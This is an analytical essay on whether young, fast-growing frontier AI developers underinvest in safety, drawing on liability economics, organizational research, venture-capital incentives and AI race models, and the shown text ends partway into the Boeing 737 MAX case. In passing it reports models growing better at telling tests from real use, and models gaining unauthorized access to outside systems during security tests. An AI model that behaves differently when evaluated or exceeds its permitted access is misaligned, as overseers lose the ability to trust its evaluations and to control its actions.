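# Do young, fast-growing AI companies systematically underinvest in safety practice?

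## What it means for an AI company to underinvest in safety

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of them are young, and several have grown very fast. Research on new ventures gives reasons to expect such companies to neglect safety. Their routines are still unsettled, their investors want rapid expansion, and their founders often hold power that outsiders cannot check. Some scholars and practitioners doubt that youth is the cause. They argue that competition pushes old and young companies alike to cut corners, or that a company founded to make AI safe can keep to that purpose despite its youth. This disagreement matters because time and experience may fix problems caused by youth but will do little if the cause is competition.

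A company underinvests in safety when it spends less on it than would be worth spending if the company counted the harm to everyone, including people who never bought its products. Applying this definition to real companies requires care in deciding what counts as safety practice and how much spending is too little.

### The companies

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division as the largest frontier developers. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also train highly capable models.

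| Developer | Founded | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1998 (DeepMind 2010) | Alphabet, a listed company |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Public shareholders |
| Meta | 2004 | Public shareholders |
| OpenAI | 2015 | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft and other investors |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Public shareholders |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public shareholders since November 2026, with its co-founders |
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX, since February 2026 |
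| DeepSeek | 2023 | Its founder and other private holders |
| Mistral | 2023 | Its founders and outside investors |

A developer's age depends on whether it is counted from the founding of the AI laboratory or of its parent company. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, which it bought in 2014, is twelve years younger than Google itself. xAI ties with DeepSeek and Mistral as the youngest developer, but it is now part of SpaceX, a rocket company founded in 2002, and would belong with the older developers if dated by its owner.

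The speed of growth is easier to show. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and it had 5,300 employees at the end of September. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). By October 2026 its annualized revenue was $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), but the rate was the same at the end of November as it had been two months earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Youth and fast growth usually go together in this industry, but a company can lose one and keep the other.

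### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice is the staff, computing power, tests, security, reporting and decision rules a company uses to prevent its products from doing serious harm. At a frontier developer, it begins during training, when researchers try to make the model behave as intended and examine its internal workings for signs that it does not. Before release, testers check whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and engineers add safeguards to block such help. Security staff guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After release, the company watches for misuse, closes offending accounts and reports incidents. It also needs a way to oversee the AI agents that now do much of the work on its own systems.

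All of this matters little unless someone has the authority to delay a release when a test goes badly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its central idea is that safeguards should increase in proportion to the risks the company identifies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. It notes that most risk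 management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

### Spending, procedures and harm

A company's safety record can be judged by how much it spends on safety, which safety procedures it has, or how much harm its products do. People arguing about AI companies often switch between these measures, although they are only loosely related.

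Figures on spending are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026. One week at one company is weak evidence for any comparison. The percentage also excludes the computing power used to serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total computing power must be smaller than 6% unless much safety work happens outside research and development.

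Outsiders rely on rougher measures. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money that goes into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses published research instead. It collects the titles of each company's research outputs, uses a language model to classify which ones concern safety, and estimates how the safety share changes over time. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the DeepMind data come from an index of papers and the other two sets come from posts the companies chose to feature on their websites. A company can also do safety work that it never publishes, or publish safety research that never changes how it releases a model.

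Procedures are easier to observe, at least on paper, but it is harder to know whether they work. Some companies let independent researchers examine their systems and records. The nonprofit evaluator METR, for example, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), begins by describing what Anthropic removed. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This gives the procedure some force, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Testing is also limited because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have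 become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A company can therefore run every test in its framework and still miss a dangerous capability.

People ultimately care about harm, but it is the poorest guide to how careful a company has been. Anthropic's share prospectus, as Nolan describes it, discloses incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers who, the company later found, were violating its usage policies. The revenue figure measures exposure to misuse, not how many of those customers hurt anyone. For the gravest harms, there may be no incidents to count. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish a company that runs a 1% risk of one each year from a company that runs a 2% risk, because the first has about a 90% chance of avoiding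 catastrophe for that long and the second has about an 82% chance.

### Three benchmarks for "too little"

A company underinvests in safety when it invests less than society would want. By this standard, it should keep adding safety measures until the next one costs more than the expected harm it prevents, whoever would suffer that harm. These amounts are hard to estimate. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, shifting computing power early from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan assumed both the starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research lowers risk, so the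 model shows how much could be at stake but cannot establish whether 6% of research computing is too little.

A company's own promises are a more practical benchmark. An outsider can compare its safety framework with its conduct and check whether it ran the tests and had the safeguards ready on time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states now require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, which gives outsiders more material for such checks. But this benchmark favors companies that promise little or nothing, even though a company that breaks an ambitious promise may still do more than its rivals. Broken promises are therefore evidence of how firmly a company keeps to its plans under pressure, and only indirect evidence of whether it spends enough on safety.

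Comparison with older companies avoids both problems and is the most relevant benchmark for judging the effect of a company's youth. If Anthropic and xAI do less than Google and Meta in similar circumstances, something about being new may explain it. But the older companies may do too little themselves, so a young company could match them and still underinvest. Older companies' safety spending is also hard to identify from their accounts, because a large company's general security department protects its AI models along with everything else, and that work may never be labeled AI safety. Several organizations grade AI developers on safety, but their grades mix comparisons between companies with judgments about what companies ought to do.

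### What "systematically" requires

The claim that young companies systematically underinvest in safety requires an effect of age or growth that remains after accounting for differences in industry, size and reporting. A few examples of careless start-ups would not be enough to show this.

Industry matters when comparing companies by age because young companies cluster in new fields, which are often dangerous for everyone in them. Comparing a three-year-old AI developer with a sixty-year-old electricity company would mix the effect of age with the difference between software and power stations. Size matters because many safety measures have a fixed cost. A team that can test for biological risk needs about the same specialists whether the company is large or small. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spends an order of magnitude more on computing than Z.ai, though they were founded only four years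 apart. If Z.ai turned out to test less, its budget would be a more likely reason than its age.

Some companies' accidents or violations are more likely to come to light than others', which creates detection bias. Anthropic's prospectus describes its security incidents partly because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks. DeepSeek files no such document in the United States. In a simple tally of known incidents, looking for failures and publishing them would count against a company.

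The three youngest of the nine developers differ from the three oldest in country, wealth and business model as well as in age, and no statistical method can separate all these influences in so small a group. Evidence from other industries, where researchers can compare thousands of companies, is therefore relevant, even though none closely resembles frontier AI.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company can invest less in safety than society would want without being badly run or breaking any law. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), gives the standard explanation. An injurer is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, and this changes how it behaves. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also considers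 an electric utility with $100 million in assets that can build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that should not exist, and once it has built one, it may spend too little on making it safe.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises. If an accident would cause harm *H*, society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. An injurer whose assets are smaller than *H* has less to lose than society does, so it spends less on care. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers are liable for any harm they cause, those with very low assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A negligence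 rule reduces the problem because an injurer that takes due care owes nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to take that care.

The reasoning about a single safety measure reduces to a comparison. Suppose the measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of harm by Δ*p*, and the company can lose at most its total value, *W*.

- Society gains from the measure if *c* < Δ*p* × *H*.
- The company gains from it if *c* < Δ*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*).

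Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by half a percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so society should want it. A company worth $1 billion can lose only that $1 billion, so the measure would save it just $5 million in expected losses, and the company declines. A company worth $1 trillion would have to pay for the whole harm, so it would save the full $50 million and buys the measure. The measure is worth buying only for companies worth more than $6 billion, because half a percent of $6 billion equals its $30 million cost.

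Now suppose the possible harm is $10 trillion and the measure costs $20 billion. The same half-point reduction in risk is worth $50 billion to society but only $5 billion to the trillion-dollar company, so this company also declines. Only a company worth more than $4 trillion would buy the measure. Anthropic's initial public offering valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

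How well this describes an AI company depends partly on what *W* means. Market value is what shareholders stand to lose, but much of it is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out before victims collected any damages. The amount a court could seize is closer to the company's liquid funds. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. Its market value and its liquid funds are both far above $10 billion and far below $10 trillion, so the choice between them does not change the example.

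Shavell treated care as effort, but a safety measure costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) drew attention to this difference. A company can't lose in a lawsuit money it has already spent on care, which makes care slightly cheaper for a company that a lawsuit could bankrupt. The discount is tiny when disaster is unlikely. If a 1% chance of disaster remains after the measure is in place, the $30 million measure effectively costs $29.7 million, and the billion-dollar company still declines it.

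Insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Cover may not exist for the largest harms. As Dina notes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Liability law offers remedies, including the two that Shavell (2005) analyzed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The model also assumes that a company cares only about its own losses. Founders or employees who care about harm to strangers would buy some safety measures that cost the company more than they are expected to save it.

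The judgment-proof problem depends on a company's wealth, and it is linked to age only because new companies usually begin poor. Fast growth reduces the problem. Within about five years of its founding, Anthropic had become rich enough that a $10 billion harm would fall on its own shareholders, which gives them a reason to prevent it that the owners of a small start-up lack. But growth may also increase the damage a company can do, since it brings more customers and more capable models. For harms larger than any company's worth, Alphabet's shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, just like Anthropic's, although Google is 23 years older. If young developers neglect safety more than old ones of similar wealth, the reason has to lie in how new organizations work.

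## The case that young, fast-growing companies neglect safety

A new company may neglect safety because it cannot yet do safety work reliably, or because its leaders have little reason to want it done. The strongest case against young AI companies rests on both claims. New organizations lack settled roles and routines, and fast-growing ones add people and products faster than they can train the people or test the products. Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies hoping that a few will become enormous, gain little from preventing disasters. Some founders treat laws as obstacles to change after launch, and some slide from small exaggerations into serious misconduct. Most of the research behind this argument is about companies outside AI. It may fit frontier AI developers poorly because they are rich, employ safety specialists and work under intense scrutiny.

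### Unsettled roles and routines

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" in 1965 for the tendency of new organizations to fail more often than established ones. People in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody has held before. Stinchcombe wrote, in a passage quoted in *Liability of Newness*, that working out those roles and how to reward people who perform them well has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency".

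Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, tested the idea on 1,030 American ventures, which they followed from the founders' first steps. The risk of failure fell from about 3.1% a month at the start to 1.5% by the fortieth month. Some earlier studies, including one of firms registered in Munich, had instead found a "liability of adolescence", in which new firms seldom failed at first but began to fail faster once they had used up their initial resources. Yang and Aldrich found no such period of low risk at the start. Ventures lasted longer if their founders kept raising money, set up routines and won recognition from outsiders, and this held after the researchers accounted for financial performance.

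These ventures had fewer than two owners on average, and survival is different from safety. Reliability links the two. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), summarizing a theory by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, explain that an organization performs reliably when its structure stays stable over time, which it achieves by formalizing its goals and standardizing how people work. Safety depends on standard routines more than most work does, because they get people to do checks they might otherwise skip. Customers complain the same day about a broken feature, but when someone skips a safety check, usually nothing happens, so nobody notices and skipping it can become a habit.

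Research on "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous operations with few accidents, also supports this case. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this research to AI. Such organizations can sometimes keep a strong safety record with unreliable components because they manage the known weaknesses. They spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who answers for each decision. A frontier developer needs this ability, since nobody fully understands its central component, the model. But *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a company can't simply install a safety culture, because the culture grows out of how people work together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a progression from "pathological" cultures, marked by blame and denial, through reactive and bureaucratic ones to cultures in which people look for hidden faults before those faults cause an accident. If that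 progression takes years, a five-year-old company is at a disadvantage.

AI developers can establish routines faster by hiring people who learned them elsewhere. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, and Yang and Aldrich reasoned that such teams bring shared ways of working. In their data, though, what founders did later mattered more than what they started with. Experienced recruits also help less when the job is new. Stinchcombe thought the burden of learning was greatest in new types of organization, and Google, like its younger rivals, had to invent the job of testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

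The companies' own safety frameworks give mixed evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them, and eight companies received 10% or less on risk culture. The chipmaker Nvidia, founded in 1993, came first with 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills. But the much younger Anthropic and xAI both scored 50%, well above most of the others. The generally low scores suggest that the whole industry is immature, regardless of company age, although they reflect what companies wrote, which may not match what they do. The claim that young companies neglect safety would fail if their procedures were as complete as those of older companies of the same size, or if companies with thin procedures had no more accidents than others.

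### Growth that outruns training

Organizations usually acquire rules as they get older and bigger. Palmer and Weiss (2021) argue in *The Unique Vulnerabilities of Entrepreneurial Ventures to Misconduct* that start-ups are vulnerable to misconduct because they have few formal roles, few written rules and only a handful of decision-makers. Theranos, for example, was a start-up that claimed it could run more than a hundred tests on a drop of blood. Tyler Shultz, a junior employee, had a safety concern because he doubted the reliability figures for the company's machine. Theranos had no compliance department, so he wrote to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, who sent him back to the executive responsible for the figures. Shultz resigned and took his concerns to state regulators.

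The danger lies in the years before a company's procedures catch up with its growth. Growth should eventually fix the problem, because a large company can afford a compliance department. But if a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of its employees have been there for less than a year. If it triples its staff, two-thirds have. The few who know the procedures must teach everyone else while doing their own jobs, often on products that didn't exist when they joined. Griffith (2016) observed in *The Ugly Unethical Underside of Silicon Valley* that people tend to assume a start-up will sort out its problems before it is big enough to do real damage. But a start-up can reach a billion-dollar valuation so quickly that the valuation is no sign of maturity.

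Palmer and Weiss mention that Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups, is known for telling them to grow 5% to 7% a week. A company that did so for a year would become 13 to 34 times larger. Anthropic's 13.5-fold rise in revenue works out at about 5% a week, so a company with thousands of employees was growing at a rate meant for companies with a handful. Revenue may exaggerate the strain on the company, because a developer can serve more customers by adding chips instead of people, and it can automate some of its checks. But it still has to test every new model, and new kinds of customers misuse models in new ways.

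One of Palmer and Weiss's examples shows that older companies can also lack procedures. In 2018 the American securities regulator penalized Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, over a tweet about taking the company private. It found that Tesla had no procedure for checking whether Musk's tweets were accurate or contained information that belonged in its official filings. Tesla was by then 15 years old and had been publicly traded for eight years, so its youth doesn't explain the gap. Rapid growth may explain it, and so may a reluctance to supervise Musk. This part of the case would fail if fast-growing companies did no more harm than slow-growing ones of the same age and size.

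### What venture investors stand to lose

A venture fund typically makes most of its money from very few of its investments. *Adventure Capital* (Pollman, 2024) explains how this shapes the companies a fund backs. The fund can lose no more than it put in, but it may make a hundred times as much, so it looks for companies that could succeed on a vast scale. It also has to sell its stake before the fund ends, usually after 10 to 12 years, so the company must grow fast.

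Suppose a fund has invested $10 million in a company that has a 5% chance of making the stake worth $1 billion and will otherwise fail completely. On average, the stake is worth $50 million. Releasing the product early, with less testing, would raise the chance of success to 6%, but it would also add two percentage points to the risk of an accident that does $1 billion of harm to strangers. The early release would gain the fund $10 million on average and cost the strangers $20 million, which the company could not afford to repay. The accident hardly matters to the fund, which would probably have lost its $10 million anyway.

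Founders have more reason than investors to be careful, because most of their money and years of their work are tied up in one company. Broughman and Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that investors overcome this caution through an unspoken bargain. The founder pursues a riskier strategy, and in return investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job when the company struggles, and have an easier exit if it fails. Investors also buy preferred shares, which pay them first if the company sells for a disappointing price, so the founder gets little from a modest success but a large reward from a huge one. People outside the bargain bear the extra risk without compensation.

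The bargain also weakens oversight of founders. Broughman and Wansley cite research finding that about 30% of venture-backed companies going public more recently had dual-class shares, up from below 10% in the 1990s and 2000s. These shares give some holders, usually the founders, more votes than others. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, had no board of directors, and Pollman notes that none of its well-known venture investors had taken a board seat.

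Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this reasoning to frontier AI. People tend to treat very small risks as zero, or to believe their own odds are better than average, and Trout thinks these biases are common in young, venture-backed start-ups. Trout adds that older firms handle rare disasters better, but mainly in mature industries that have already had a catastrophe. Google is an older firm, but frontier AI is not such an industry, so Google may not have this advantage in its AI work.

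Wealth weakens the investor argument most. Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. They could pay for a $10 billion accident, though not a $10 trillion one. The lopsided bet also disappears as a company becomes valuable. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion has a great deal to lose from a disaster and cannot hope to make a hundred times the investment, because the company would then be worth more than the whole world produces in a year.

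Even so, a rich company may skimp on safety if it is burning through its money. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners want their company to survive so that they can keep its future profits. The company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat to its survival is a ruinous lawsuit. But if the main threat is weak profits, every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer, and the company takes even less care than Shavell's judgment-proof model predicts. OpenAI, which lost $21 billion in 2025, had more reason to worry about profits than Google did. Weak profits can threaten a company of any age, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a problem that youth does not explain either. To show that venture funding makes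 things worse, researchers would need to find more harm at venture-backed companies than at similar companies with other sources of money.

### Launching before the law is settled

In a 2017 article, the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry used the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for building a business whose plan depends partly on changing the law. Uber, a well-known example, launched its car service in San Francisco in 2010, and regulators ordered it to stop within months. It kept operating and gained customers who would object to losing it. In 2013 California created a new legal category for such services. By then many people already used them, which made them harder to ban than a proposed service.

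Griffith found that founders admired how Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, had repeatedly ignored legal roadblocks. A political consultant to Uber told her that these admirers overlooked the company's careful negotiations with regulators in many cities. The consultant had an interest in making Uber look responsible, but the point matters because founders who copy only the defiance leave out the negotiations that were also part of Uber's strategy.

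A founder who profits from ignoring a rule is a poor judge of whether the rule protects anyone. Palmer and Weiss cite Talkspace, an online therapy start-up that they say breached confidentiality by the way it analyzed recordings of patients' sessions. Start-ups can also go further before anyone stops them. Pollman observes that regulators with limited resources may concentrate on large, established companies, and that new products often fall into gaps between existing rules.

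Pollman uses OpenAI to illustrate the problem. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world warning governments about the dangers of AI. On the same tour he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over new European Union rules, then backed down when lawmakers objected. He also said he preferred to keep OpenAI private because, once it developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely". Pollman thought the episode raised doubts about how sincerely AI companies welcomed regulation.

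The comparison with Uber is weak, however. Uber kept operating after regulators told it to stop, while Altman was objecting to rules that had not yet taken effect, as companies of every age do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were hardly any laws on frontier AI safety for it to break. Copyright is a closer parallel, since developers trained their models on protected works before courts had settled whether they needed permission, but that dispute is about ownership, not safety. Now that some jurisdictions have safety laws, the premise is easier to test. If it is right, young developers should break or stretch those laws more often than Google and Meta do.

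### From exaggeration to misconduct

Start-ups have to persuade people to believe in things that do not exist yet, so some exaggeration is normal. Palmer and Weiss describe how it can grow into fraud. A founder promises rapid growth to attract investors, who then treat the promise as a target. If the company misses the target, it may have to sell new shares at a lower price, and everyone will see that it is in trouble. To avoid this, the founder may hide the shortfall and raise more money with an even bolder promise. Each step is small, public and hard to reverse, and people who take one find reasons to take the next.

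Gleason, Kannan and Rauch (2022), in *Fraud in Startups*, blame the way investors fund startups. Each round depends on growth since the last one, which gives founders about 12 to 15 months to produce results. Investors may tolerate a culture of "fake it till you make it" because they too gain if the next buyer pays more.

At Theranos, this process ended in harm to patients. The company first overstated how well its prototype worked, then misled investors about the machine's reliability over successive funding rounds, and finally concealed how it was really testing patients' blood. Pollman notes that some patients suffered after false cancer diagnoses. Many other cases involve dishonesty but no danger. For example, employees and contractors of the vegan-food company Hampton Creek secretly bought its mayonnaise from shops, allegedly to make it look popular, though the company told reporters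 it was checking quality.

Exaggeration seems to be common among start-ups. A consultant who checks them for investors told Griffith that three-quarters of the 150 he had examined gave misleading or deliberately incomplete information. Gleason and colleagues cite a study of 98 private companies, each worth at least $1 billion, that faced 1,723 lawsuits over an average of two and a half years, or about seven per company per year. Most of the suits alleged fraud. Neither figure is compared with one for older companies, and wealthy companies attract lawsuits whether or not they have done anything wrong. Palmer and Weiss picked their cases, some famous and some little known, to illustrate misconduct. They left out Amazon, Google and Facebook as too well established, though they acknowledged that each had had scandals. Their work can explain how misconduct develops in a start-up, but not whether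 start-ups misbehave more often than older companies.

An AI developer may overstate how careful it will be, much as a startup may overstate its future sales. A company that has published a safety framework might run a shortened test before an urgent release and call it adequate, then rewrite the framework before the next release to drop the requirement for the full test. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because hardly any of them can repeat the company's internal safety tests. Anyone can try a released model and discover that it is less capable than advertised, whereas Theranos gave few employees access to its machine. A developer can therefore exaggerate its caution more easily than its model's abilities.

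AI developers have less room to mislead people than most start-ups because they face more scrutiny. Investors valued the office-rental company WeWork at $47 billion before its preparations to go public exposed the founder's self-dealing. Anthropic has already been through that process, and its prospectus disclosed embarrassing security incidents. Researchers, journalists and governments also watch frontier developers far more closely than anyone watched Theranos in its early years. The idea of a slippery slope would lose its support if companies that stretched the truth early on were no more likely to deceive people later.

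### Predictions

The case implies four patterns that researchers can look for.

| Prediction | Why it should hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New companies have more accidents | They lack settled roles and routines | Equal accident rates among new and old companies doing similar work at a similar scale |
| Growth pressure leads to more harm | Staff and products arrive faster than training and testing | Harm that stays the same when targets rise |
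| Founder control leads to more violations | Nobody can overrule a founder who takes excessive risks | Equal violation rates once researchers account for age, size and the chance of detection |
| Safety improves with age | People learn their roles, and procedures catch up | Companies that stay as careless as they began, or become more so |

Accident rates at new airlines, the survival of firms in Oregon and fraud at venture-backed companies all bear on these predictions.

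The claim that companies become safer with age needs the most careful test. If careless companies tend to close early, the remaining old companies will look safer on average even if none of them has learned anything. The abstract of Henderson's *Firm Strategy and Age Dependence* (1999) describes the liability of newness as a selection process that favors older, more reliable organizations. Researchers therefore have to follow the same companies over time to see whether they improve. Age may also make companies less safe. Kelly and Amburgey point out that the standard procedures that make an organization reliable also create strong pressure against change. An old company could therefore end up testing its newest models for outdated risks.

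If accidents fall as companies age, whatever their rate of growth, young companies probably have more of them because they lack routines, and experience should help. If harm rises with growth pressure at companies of every age, youth matters only because young companies tend to grow fast, and a 28-year-old company racing to release a new model would deserve as much suspicion as a five-year-old one.

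## Two rival explanations: competition and founding purpose

If competition is the real cause of neglect, any company in a close race with weak rules will spend too little on safety, and it is a coincidence that most AI developers are young companies. People who started AI companies because AI worried them have a different objection to blaming youth. They believe founders can build lasting caution into a company before it has any customers. If they are right, some young companies should be more careful than old ones.

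### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

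Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, two things happen.

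- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting another team win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, the risk is 80%. With two teams, it falls to 50%. The risk also falls if skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting safety. Doubling *µ* to 2 reduces the risk with five teams from 80% to 60%.

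The result changes if teams know more. When each team knows its own skill, weak teams take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The most skilled team still wins, so the danger is greatest when even the best team isn't very good. When every team knows everyone's skill, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. The formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 2:

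| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With a *µ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak and desperate.

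Frontier AI is closest to the last column, since anyone can test a released AI system and see roughly who is ahead. Company age isn't a variable in the model. It could matter indirectly if young companies were less skilled or cared more about winning, but an old company in the same position would take the same risks.

The model simplifies AI development into a race with a single finish line, whereas developers release one system after another and can learn from each. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking.

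### When buyers, courts and regulators fail to reward safety

Plenty of industries are competitive without being especially dangerous. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market first, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggest that they don't race to the bottom because unsafe products cost them too much. Buyers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators set minimum standards. New drug companies face the same pressures as old ones, so how mature the industry is may matter more than how mature the company is.

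Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that helps fly their plane. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor plan if an accident might be irreversible. Developers may also underestimate the danger, and many of the people harmed will not be customers. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and developers can move abroad to avoid a country's rules. Some jurisdictions have passed AI safety laws since 2019, but most of these problems remain.

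Even a company with no competitors would spend too little on safety under these conditions. Competition makes this worse, because a company that cuts safety to move faster gives the others a reason to do the same. They may all end up in about the same competitive position as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all of them be careful, but none wants to be the only one. They expect companies to cooperate more readily if they trust one another, share the benefits of cooperation and the harm if it fails, lose little when someone else cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves.

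The argument assumes that being first is an advantage, which is not guaranteed. Late entrants can copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of a head start. They present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Anthropic's recent conduct fits that scenario. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that the company was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. This behavior is consistent with a collective action problem, but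 also with a company that never intended to slow down.

### An old company in a race

Boeing was 94 years old in December 2010, when its competitor Airbus announced the A320neo, a short-haul jet with engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering replacing its 737 with an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had long bought its new planes from Boeing, agreed to buy 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an updated 737 that it could deliver sooner than a new design.

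The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled in some maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

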